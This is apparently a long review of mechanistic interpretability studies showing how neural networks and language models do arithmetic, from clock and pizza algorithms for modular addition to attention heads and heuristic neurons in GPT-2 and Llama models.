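Take $p = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$. The sum is 8, so the answer is 1. With $k = 1$, the point for 3 is (−0.90, 0.43) and the point for 5 is (−0.22, −0.97). The two formulas for the sum give (0.62, 0.78), which is the point for 1. The candidates then score as follows:

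| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $k = 2$ | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| $k = 3$ | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum of the first two | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |
| Sum of all three | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

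With one frequency, 1 scores only 0.38 higher than the next-best answer. Two frequencies widen the margin to 1.60 and three to 3.50, because a wrong answer that is close on one circle is far away on another. The network trained by Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.990 at frequency 35.

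The attention heads do part of the multiplication, as well as moving information. A head's attention weight on $a$ varies as a wave in $a$ and $b$, and the vector it copies from there contains the sine and cosine of $a$, so weighting the vector multiplies the wave by the sine and cosine. Two of the four heads work this way, each at a single frequency. The other two mainly make the sines and cosines larger.

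Most neurons also specialised in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula using a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. These neurons respond to many different sums in a repeating pattern, so the network had no neurons for particular numbers.

Nanda and colleagues tested the account by replacing the activations of those 433 neurons with the values from the formulas. Accuracy did not change, and the loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by 3%. They then kept only the ten directions in the MLP's activations that correspond to the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, which halved the loss. Removing those ten directions made the network worse than one that gives every answer the same probability. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with other frequencies.

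The account also explained the delay in grokking. The circular algorithm formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while accuracy on new sums stayed low. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks can solve the same task in more than one way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. Constant weights cannot carry information about the inputs $a$ or $b$, so the heads in the second network could not multiply the inputs, but the network still learned the task.

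Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". Both place the numbers on circles. The pizza algorithm then takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle:

$$\frac{\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same sum modulo $p$ have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in. It can do so with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The resulting score is

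$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. In the example with $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, the factor for 3 and 5 is 0.62, so the margin shrinks from 0.38 to 0.23. For 2 and 6, which also add up to 1 modulo 7 but lie almost opposite each other, the margin shrinks to 0.08. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs therefore have their midpoint at the centre, although one sum is 8 and the other is 10.

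This weakness let Zhong and colleagues tell the algorithms apart. When they restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs, and the clock formula about 75%. The network then got 32.8% of sums right and failed on pairs that were particular distances apart. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others.

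Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that kept only part of their learned attention. As that share grew, the networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a larger share. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which they left for future work. Their threshold for "circular" was strict, so some of the rest may have been close to circular.

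Researchers still dispute whether the clock and the pizza are two different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In its classic form, the theorem implies that two remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. In the table above, the wave for $k = 1$ is positive for 0, 1 and 2, the wave for $k = 2$ for 1, 4 and 5, and the wave for $k = 3$ for 1, 3 and 6, so all three are positive only for 1. McCracken and colleagues argue that neurons narrow down the answer in a similar way, whatever arithmetic produces their activations. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of $p$, and the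 clocks, pizzas and MLPs they trained fitted this prediction well.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that clock networks have the same disc-shaped geometry as pizza networks, which removes one of the supposed differences between them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features outside transformers, in an image-generating model that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but Zhong and colleagues found that only a minority of their networks were circular, which suggests that the arrangement depends on how the network is built and trained.

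Modular addition is circular, so circles are a natural solution. They are less obviously useful for ordinary numbers, but later research found helices, which combine circles with a line, in large language models.

### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small learned from ordinary web text and had no special training in arithmetic. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, examined how it completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The tokeniser splits 1732 into 17 and 32, so the model has to supply a two-digit ending, which should be greater than 32. Their measure was the total probability of valid endings minus the total probability of invalid ones:

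$$\sum_{y > 32} p_y - \sum_{y \le 32} p_y .$$

Over 10,000 such sentences with various starting years, the model averaged 81.7%.

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the components responsible, with a corrupted sentence that differed only in having a starting year ending in 01 instead of 32. When patched, a component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 instead raises the probability of years after 01, including wrong ones such as 15. Patching the direct paths to the output showed that the MLPs in the last four layers, 8 to 11, mattered most. Hanna and colleagues then traced the paths back to seven attention heads that supply these MLPs with the 32: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head.

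These heads attend from the final position to the starting year. The logit lens showed that their outputs favour that year, so they pass on 32 without computing which years are later. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the scores of the years after 32. MLP 11 does the same, but mostly for the next 50 years or so, which keeps the war to a plausible length. MLP 8 works mainly through the later MLPs. Corrupting its direct path to the output reduced performance by 14%, while corrupting its paths through the later MLPs reduced it by 39%.

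When Hanna and colleagues let the correct input reach the output only through this circuit, the model still scored 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of its original performance. When they corrupted only the circuit, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning that the model gave more probability to invalid years than to valid ones. The circuit was therefore largely sufficient and necessary for this task.

The neurons in MLP 10 compute "greater than" together. No single neuron could do it, because the correct set of years starts at 33 for one sentence and at 61 for another, and a neuron can only scale one fixed value vector, which cannot move the starting point. Hanna and colleagues added up the contributions of the ten most important neurons and got a rough version of the right pattern, which became sharper when they included more neurons.

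They could not establish how the neurons use the year. The activations entering the MLPs were arranged in order of starting year, but ablating the directions that showed this order changed performance little. Even deleting all the information about the year that a linear probe could extract from the heads' outputs left the score at 64.7%.

The circuit also worked for some other sentences. On "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", it recovered 98.8% of the model's performance, and on a sentence about a range of prices it recovered 88.9%. But on "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model used the same circuit and wrongly predicted later years. It made the same mistake with years BC. On "1732 is smaller than 17", where a greater number would have been right, the model relied on other components and repeated 32. The name "greater-than circuit"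 therefore overstates what the circuit does, which is to make larger numbers more likely in certain kinds of sentences, whether or not the meaning calls for them.

### Successor heads

Head 9.1 of GPT-2 small also stood out when Gould, Ho and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" and applied the logit lens to the output of every head. It was the only head to rank the correct day above the other six for all seven days, and it ranked the correct month first for eleven of the twelve months. Heads 6.9 and 7.10, which are also in the greater-than circuit, favoured the day already in the prompt, much as they favour the starting year.

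On average, head 9.1 put only about a fifth of its attention on the day and much of the rest on the marker at the start of the text, a typical attention sink. When the researchers made it attend only to the day, the model's predictions improved. The full model was poor at continuing from one number to the next, but a stripped-down circuit with the head's attention fixed on the number got 83 out of 100 right.

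Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, then looked for such heads in other models. They tested what a head would do if it attended entirely to one token $t$, by computing

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E\, t),$$

where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $\text{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP and $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. A head passes on "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than any other day. The test set had eight kinds of sequence, including numbers up to 200, number words, months and letters. A head that passed on more than half of all the tokens counted as a successor head.

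Gould and colleagues found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though GPT-2 Large had none. In Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 scored eight times as high as the next best head.

Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of Pythia-1.4B's first MLP, which is the successor head's input in this test, to see how one head can handle both "Monday" and 2. Numbers with the same last digit tended to share their most important feature. One feature was active for 2, 32 and 172, and also for "February" and "twelve". They called these "mod-10 features", because each corresponds to a remainder after division by 10. When they passed such a feature through the successor head, it raised the scores of numbers ending in the next digit.

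Two other methods supported this. A linear probe trained only on numerals to predict the remainder was right for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as number words and months. Many of the individual neurons most important to the head also fired in a pattern that repeated every ten numbers. Gould and colleagues then used the features to edit tokens. When they subtracted the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. Edits to a smaller digit often failed, because the head favours larger values in general and the features do not account for this. The features also failed to explain how the head handles days of the week and letters.

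Head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B does more than count up. Gould and colleagues ran the model on 128 samples of ordinary text and collected the places where removing this head's direct contribution lowered the score of the correct next token more than removing any other head's. Succession accounted for 43.4% of these cases. In another 23.8% the head helped to complete an acronym, for example by adding the D of "Defense" to "OSD", and in 18.9% it favoured a later item that was not the immediate successor. On all 64 numbered lists tested, it was the most important head. This is strong evidence that the model uses the head to continue lists, but it doesn't prove that the model would fail without it. Similar attention patterns also appear when models count items.

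### Number comparison across model families

Successor heads gave some support to the universality hypothesis. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the student research workshop of the ACL, a language processing conference, tested it more directly. The study covered six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters: four from Alibaba's Qwen family, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. The prompt was "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", with different numbers each time, and every model got at least 98% right.

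The corrupted prompts swapped the two numbers, which turns a "Yes" into a "No". In Qwen2.5-3B, patching head 24.5 at the final position recovered 37% of the difference between the two runs, and patching head 24.7 recovered 20%. No other head reached 8%. The same two heads ranked highest for two-digit and eight-digit numbers.

Bhardia and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The outputs of both heads formed separate groups for "Yes" and "No" prompts. The residual stream showed the same separation on entering layer 25, but not on entering layer 24. Adding a multiple of the main direction to either head's output shifted the model between "Yes" and "No" roughly in proportion to the amount added.

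| Model | Strongest head (share recovered) | Second strongest head | Separation before the strongest head's layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 (32%) | 17.11 (28%) | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 (37%) | 24.7 (20%) | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 (33%) | 23.0 (17%) | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 (22%) | 20.1 (13%) | No |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.4 (23%) | 13.21 (9%) | Yes, from layer 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.8 (8%) | 38.14 (7%) | Yes, partly from layer 18 |

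All four Qwen models had one or two heads in the middle or later layers that seemed to introduce the answer. In the two smallest models, Bhardia and colleagues also traced a clear path from a single earlier head to both of these heads, and from there towards neurons that favour "Yes" or "No". They report much weaker connections in the two larger models, so the evidence for a shared circuit is best in the two smallest.

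In Llama 3 and Gemma 2, the "Yes" and "No" prompts were already separate before the strongest head's layer. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these heads amplify an existing signal and the computation is spread over more components. Gemma 2 fits this description well, since its best head recovered only 8%. Llama 3 fits it less well, because its strongest head stands out more from its second-strongest than Qwen2.5-7B's does. The case for a different mechanism in Llama 3 therefore depends mostly on the earlier separation. Tokenisation can't explain the whole difference between the families, because Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits, as Qwen does, while Llama 3 groups up to three digits.

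The separation test uses only the two directions of greatest variation, so it could miss an answer that the Qwen models hold earlier in a weaker direction, where a trained probe would find it. Every prompt also used the sign ">", so a larger first number always meant "Yes". The heads in the Qwen models may represent the answer "Yes" rather than the relation "greater than", and prompts with "<" would be needed to tell which.

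## Heads that carry operands and operators in arithmetic, from 2023

To answer "What is the sum of 11 and 7?", a model has to combine two numbers and an operation into a number that the question doesn't contain, whereas comparing two numbers only requires picking the larger one. In 2023, researchers began to trace how ordinary language models do this kind of arithmetic and which attention heads bring the numbers and the operation together.

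### From the numbers to the last token

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used causal mediation analysis, the form of activation patching that earlier researchers had applied to gender bias. Their main model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They ran it on two questions with the same wording but different numbers, and copied the output of one attention block or MLP at one token from the first run into the second. They then measured how far the probabilities shifted towards the first question's answer, using the formula that Naganna and colleagues later applied to arithmetic neurons.

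Patches had large effects in the first MLP at the number tokens and, at the last token, in the attention blocks of layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. This suggests that attention moves information about the numbers to the last token, where MLPs compute the answer. But changing the numbers usually changes the answer too, so a late MLP could matter because it represents the numbers or because it represents the result.

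To separate the effects of the operands from those of the result, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs with the same result, such as "the sum of 25 and 7" and "the sum of 14 and 18". The late MLPs' share of the total MLP effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. The attention effect kept much the same shape and peaked at layer 13 in both tests. So the attention blocks mostly carry the operands, while the late MLPs supply the result. The late MLPs' share also fell steeply in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA trained further on arithmetic.

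The late MLPs mattered much less for other tasks. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to retrieve a number from the question and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact. Fine-tuning Pythia 2.8B raised its accuracy on questions with three numbers from about 1% to about 40%, and the late MLPs' share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

Stolfo and colleagues also changed the operation while keeping the numbers, for example asking for the product of 11 and 7 instead of their sum. The same attention blocks and late MLPs at the last token had large effects. Since both questions contain the same numbers, the attention blocks must carry something besides the operands, most likely the operation. But they patched whole attention blocks, so the experiment doesn't show which heads carry it.

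*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found a similar division of labour in models that are good at arithmetic, but the division isn't absolute. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads restored more than 80% of the effect of patching all of them. Some of these heads carried the operands, but others carried information about the sum, which came mainly from earlier MLPs.

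### Operand heads and operator heads in Llama 2

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, looked for individual heads that affect arithmetic in Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They paired calculations such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with sentences with no calculation, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to". Using path patching, they replaced one head's output at the last token of the calculation with its output on the matching sentence and recorded how the right answer's score changed.

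Replacing head 12.22 lowered that score by 14.0%. Zhang and colleagues called a head "key" if the drop exceeded 5%, and fewer than 5% of the 1,024 heads qualified. Most key heads were in layers 12 to 17. The MLPs had almost no effect before layer 17 and much larger effects afterwards, consistent with the order Stolfo and colleagues had found. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B also had few key heads, mostly in the middle layers.

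Zhang and colleagues labelled the heads by averaging their attention from the last token over 1,000 prompts. They classed heads 12.22 and 13.11 as operand heads because they attended mostly to the numbers, and heads 14.2 and 11.8 as operator heads because they attended mostly to symbols and words such as "+", "minus" and "times".

Both sentences contain 42 and 34, and patching reveals only heads whose output differs between them. The operand heads must therefore behave differently when there is no calculation to do. They might attend less to the numbers, or copy different information from them.

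Next, Zhang and colleagues replaced the key heads' outputs with their average outputs on the sentences without a calculation. Accuracy on their own arithmetic problems fell by about 70%, while removing randomly chosen heads changed it by no more than about 2%. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, accuracy fell from 34.7% to 11.8%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice humanities test barely changed, from 42.9% to 42.6%. So the heads matter far more for arithmetic than for that test, which doesn't measure whether they also matter for other uses of numbers, such as copying a date.

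Zhang and colleagues repeated the search on GSM8K, a set of harder word problems, by changing requests such as "Calculate the number of gigabytes still available" into "Describe the location of gigabytes still available". Six of the ten strongest heads were the same as before. Removing those six lowered accuracy by 56% on the original problems and 52% on GSM8K, while removing the other four lowered it by 2% and 26% respectively. Those four attended mainly to ordinary text, such as a full stop or "GB", and the researchers suggest that these heads help with understanding the problem.

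Finally, they trained only the 32 highest-ranked heads on mathematical problems and compared the result with training the whole model.

| Test (accuracy of Llama-2-7B, %) | Before training | All parameters trained | 32 heads trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.6 | 24.6 | 27.4 |
| AddSub | 30.5 | 53.7 | 50.6 |
| SingleEq | 65.4 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| SVAMP | 34.7 | 50.3 | 55.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.0 | 40.5 | 46.4 |
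| CSQA (question answering) | 59.8 | 54.0 | 59.6 |

Training the 32 heads improved three of the four mathematical scores more than full training did, and it preserved performance on the two general tests. It changed about 1% of the parameters and ran more than three times as fast. The result is useful for fine-tuning but is weaker evidence that the heads are specialised, because changing so few parameters might protect general abilities whichever heads are chosen, and the comparison doesn't include 32 random heads.

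### From "3 + 5 =" to "8" in Llama-7B

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, ranked the 1,024 heads in the original Llama-7B by setting each to zero in turn and testing the model on 1,600 two-digit problems. Accuracy fell by at most 2 points for 976 of the heads and by 10 or more for only three. Two of those three mattered mainly for particular operations.

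| Two-digit problems (accuracy, %) | Intact model | Without head 17.22 | Without head 14.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 96.8 | 42.9 | 92.5 |
| Subtraction | 94.4 | 72.3 | 93.2 |
| Multiplication | 56.6 | 50.5 | 51.3 |
| Division | 51.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |

Head 17.22 is therefore important for addition and subtraction, and head 14.19 for division. No head was comparably important for multiplication. This specialisation differs from that of Zhang and colleagues' operator heads, because a head can be important for division without carrying the information that the operation is division.

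Yu and Ananiadou suggest that these heads store memorised one-digit facts. Removing them did similar damage to one-, two- and three-digit problems, and to steps with and without carrying. But removing a head that only passed on the numbers would have much the same effect, because the model can't calculate anything without those numbers.

To find out what head 17.22 affects, they developed comparative neuron analysis. It scores each neuron by how much its contribution raises the log probability of the final answer:

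$$\text{importance} = \log p(w \mid x + A + m\,v) - \log p(w \mid x + A).$$

Here $w$ is the answer, $x$ is the residual stream entering the layer, $A$ is what the layer's attention adds, and $m\,v$ is the neuron's activation times its value vector. Yu and Ananiadou calculated this score in the intact model and again with head 17.22 removed. The head influences the answer through the neurons whose scores fall most.

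On "3 + 5 =", the largest fall was in neuron 3696 of layer 28. Its value vector promotes "8", "eight", "VIII" and the French and German words for eight. Without the head, its activation fell from 6.21 to 0.95 and its importance from 0.82 to 0.13. Neuron 7164 in layer 25 and neuron 5769 in layer 19, which also promote "eight", became much less active too.

The analysis describes a chain of four stages:

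1. Neurons in the early layers add information at the tokens "3" and "5". The logit lens shows nothing meaningful in their value vectors at first. After passing through the attention matrices of layer 15, one of them favours "three", "III" and "triple".
2. Attention layers transfer this information to the last token.
3. Head 17.22 helps to activate neuron 5769 in layer 19 and other neurons that favour "8".
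4. The neuron in layer 19 helps to activate those in layers 25 and 28, and together they raise the score of "8".

Yu and Ananiadou then tested the chain on other one-digit additions and subtractions. Removing the 99 most important late neurons eliminated all correct answers, while removing all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31 lowered accuracy by only 3.9%. The second result is more informative, because the method had selected the 99 neurons for raising the answer's probability. It also selected a new set for each problem, so these are not general-purpose arithmetic neurons. In the early layers, removing 1,953 neurons that favoured words for numbers or operations lowered accuracy by 53.9%, compared with 2.6% for the same number of random neurons.

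The results for GPT-J were similar but weaker. Removing head 13.9 lowered accuracy on subtraction from 78.6% to 41.8%, but on addition only from 97% to 94%. Removing the top 99 late neurons for subtraction lowered accuracy by 58.4%, and removing all the other late neurons lowered it by 37.5%, so more of GPT-J's calculation must take place outside the selected neurons.

### A sparse route for the operands

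In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) investigated how little communication between tokens a model needs for arithmetic. They studied Llama-3-8B on problems it can answer with one token, such as 42 + 20 − 15. At the end of a "waiting" period, they replaced each token's vector with its average over prompts that had the same token in that place but different numbers elsewhere. The average preserves the token and the type of problem but removes information about the other numbers.

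The model still worked when the waiting period covered layers 0 to 14, but failed when it also covered layer 15. Mamidanna and colleagues then let only the last token attend to the others, and only in layers 15 and 16. Every token could still attend to the start-of-text marker, an attention sink that the model needs. On A + B + C, this restricted model answered 99.5% of the problems that the full model got right, so the model doesn't need to add A and B at an earlier token before it adds C.

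The stripped-down model still got 95.5% right with 59 of the 64 heads in those two layers removed. Of the remaining five, head 16.21 attended to the first number, 15.13 to the second and 15.3 to the third. Removing 59 of the 64 heads from the otherwise intact model left 98.8% accuracy, and the same five heads mattered there. Mamidanna and colleagues note that earlier work on two-number problems had also found important heads in these layers.

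The route worked less well for some other operations, recovering 85% of the correct answers on two-number addition and 71% on multiplication. It recovered all the correct answers when the addition was phrased as "The sum of A and B is". But it recovered only 0.5% when the same addition appeared as a word problem about cookies and 0.1% when it appeared as Python code, although the full model solved more than 99% of both. The model probably needs tokens to exchange information earlier in these cases, for example to connect each number with its owner or its variable, and the stripped-down version blocks those exchanges.

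Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J also needed more layers of transfer. Their best routes used seven or eight and recovered 44% to 79% of the correct answers, depending on the operation.

This experiment gives little evidence about operators, because each average was over problems with different numbers but the same operation. The averaged vector at the last token could already encode that the problem was an addition. Layers 15 and 16 are therefore enough to deliver the numbers once the model has information about the operation, which might have arrived in earlier layers.

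### The operation arrives before the numbers

*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that they can. The researchers wrote pairs of word problems with the same numbers but different operations. For example, someone with 5 apples has 8 after buying 3, or 2 after eating 3. Neither problem contains a plus or minus sign, so the model has to infer the operation from the situation.

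In an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, attention moved information about the operation to the last token at about layers 13 and 14. It then moved information about the numbers at layers 15 and 16, the layers that Mamidanna and colleagues had identified. The MLPs began to compute the answer at about layer 18.

Cheng and colleagues checked this order by copying activations at the last token from a problem that required 5 + 3 into one that required 11 − 7. If the copied activations contained only the operation, the model should calculate 11 + 7 = 18. The probability of 18 rose when they patched layer 13 and peaked at layer 14. It fell from layer 15, as the copied activations began to include the 5 and the 3, and by layer 18 the model answered 8.

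The operation could also come from a problem without numbers. Copying activations from a problem that required $x - y$ into one that required 5 + 3 shifted the model's preference from 8 to 2, even when the two problems had different stories. The copied activations therefore seem to represent subtraction in a form that the model can apply to other numbers. This result is much stronger evidence for that than a high attention weight on a minus sign would be.

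Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B also registered the operation before they computed the answer, though in later layers. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) reports the same order. In its tests, changing only the operations had an effect mostly in layers up to 36, while changing only the numbers had an effect at layer 40, where attention heads moved the numbers towards the answer.

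### What an operator head encodes

None of this shows that the operator heads found by Zhang and colleagues carry the operation. Their labels reflect where the heads attend, which doesn't determine what the heads copy. A head might attend to "+" because a sign usually stands between two numbers, and pass on only that there is something to calculate. Heads 14.2 and 11.8 don't seem to follow position alone, since in "A to the power of B" they attend mainly to "power" rather than the words around it. But a head could recognise the word that names an operation without passing on to later layers which operation it is.

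What a head can copy from a token also depends on what earlier layers have stored there. In "42 plus 34", the vector at "plus" may already contain information about 42, and the vector at "34" may contain information about the addition, so an operator head could carry part of an operand and an operand head could carry the operator. The label "operand head" may also be too simple, since *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) split the attention of Llama-3.1-8B into sparsely active units and found that each arithmetic unit fetches certain operands according to several unrelated rules.

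A test of an operator head requires changing the operation while keeping the numbers fixed. Three of the studies did this, but none did it for an individual named head.

| Study | What differs between the runs | Parts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | The numbers or the operation | Whole attention blocks and MLPs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether there is a calculation | Single heads and whole MLPs |
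| Yu and Ananiadou | Whether a head or neuron is active | Single heads and neurons |
| Mamidanna and colleagues | The numbers | Whole layers and single heads |
| Cheng and colleagues | The numbers, the operation or both | Whole layers, attention blocks and MLPs |
| *A Four-Stage Decomposition* | The numbers or the operations | The residual stream |

A direct test would be to copy the output of head 14.2 from "11 + 7 =" into "11 × 7 =". If the head encodes the operation, the model's answer should shift from 77 towards 18. Copying the output from "20 + 5 =" instead should have the same effect, since the operation is still addition. A shift towards 25 would mean that the head also carries the numbers.

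## Arithmetic neurons as many partial rules, from 2024

After attention heads bring the numbers and the operation to the last token, the late MLPs turn them into an answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-3-8B does this with thousands of neurons that each follow a crude rule, such as raising the scores of numbers from 150 to 180. They called this collection a "bag of heuristics". Researchers could reasonably have expected a single algorithm, because small networks trained on modular addition use one.

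### The circuit in Llama-3-8B

Nikankin and colleagues used bare calculations such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300, and kept only those the model got right. They replaced the output of one head or MLP at a time with its output on another, randomly chosen calculation, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured the effect with Stolfo and colleagues' formula.

Only six attention heads, together with all the MLPs, were enough to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.96 on addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90. Three heads belonged to the circuits for all four operations. Head 16.21 attends from the equals sign to the first number, head 15.13 to the second and head 2.2 to the operator. Mamidanna and colleagues later found that heads 16.21 and 15.13 attend to the same positions in problems with three numbers.

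To find out what these three heads copy, Nikankin and colleagues blocked all earlier attention into the token that each head reads, so that the token's vector could contain nothing about other tokens. Performance did not change. Head 2.2 therefore seems to pass on the sign without the numbers, which means its output should differ between two calculations only if their signs differ. Since the head also mattered in the patching experiments, it probably encodes which operation to perform. Such evidence was missing for the operator heads in Llama-2-7B, but a test that changed only the sign would be more direct.

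The first MLP processes the numbers before any of these heads read them. One of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, another for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers near 17 or 170. A linear probe could recover the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from about layer 16 onwards. Nikankin and colleagues therefore patched the neurons in those later layers one by one. Keeping the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and replacing the others with their average activations preserved most of the model's performance. On average, two operations shared 54% of their combined set of important neurons.

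### Five kinds of rule

For each of these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation at the equals sign for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots showed a simple pattern, such as straight bands for a neuron that depends only on the first number, or diagonal stripes for one that depends on the sum. The researchers distinguished five kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | When the neuron fires | Example from Llama-3-8B |
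|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the answer lies in an interval | Layer 24, neuron 12439: differences from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | An operand or the answer leaves a certain remainder | Layer 29, neuron 1647: differences divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the answer has certain digits in certain places | Layer 31, neuron 2919: sums with 6 as the tens digit |
| Equal operands | Both numbers are the same | Layer 30, neuron 8806: subtraction, where it favours 0 |
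| Several results | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | A set such as 4, 5 and 7 |

When a rule concerns the answer, the neuron's value vector usually promotes answers that fit it. For example, the neuron for differences divisible by 8 promotes 192, 384 and 288. When a rule concerns only one operand, the value vector often promotes no coherent set of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that such neurons supply information to later neurons instead of promoting an answer directly.

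A program assigned the labels. For a rule covering $k$ calculations, it found the $k$ calculations on which the neuron was most active, and gave the neuron the rule's label if the rule covered at least 60% of them. For rules about the answer, it first multiplied the activation by the score that the neuron's value vector gave to the correct answer. A neuron could receive several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons examined for each operation received at least one.

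The 60% threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. A rule that covers ten values of the first number applies to about 3% of calculations, so a 60% overlap is very unlikely to occur by chance. The rule "the first number is even" applies to half of them, so even a neuron unrelated to evenness would overlap by about 50%.

### How four rules single out 158

Suppose four neurons fire on "226 − 68 =" and each adds 1 to the score of every number that fits its rule. The range rule belongs to the neuron in layer 24. The other three are illustrative rules of the kinds in the table, and the equal weights are a simplification.

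| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Tens digit is 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 458 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No single rule is enough to identify the answer, because the range fits 31 numbers and one number in ten ends in 8. Together, the rules give 158 the highest score, much as the waves in the modular networks were all positive only at the right answer.

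The model can also answer correctly without some of the rules. Without the remainder rule or the tens-digit rule, 158 still ranks first. But without the range rule it ties with 458 and 758, and without the last-digit rule it ties with 152 and 155.

### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested the labels by setting all the neurons with a given label to zero. They compared 100 calculations that fit the label's rule with 100 that did not. Accuracy on the calculations that fit fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and for most rules it fell less on the calculations that did not fit. They attribute the remaining accuracy to the other rules that support each answer, as in the example, and to neurons that do not fire on some of the calculations their rule covers.

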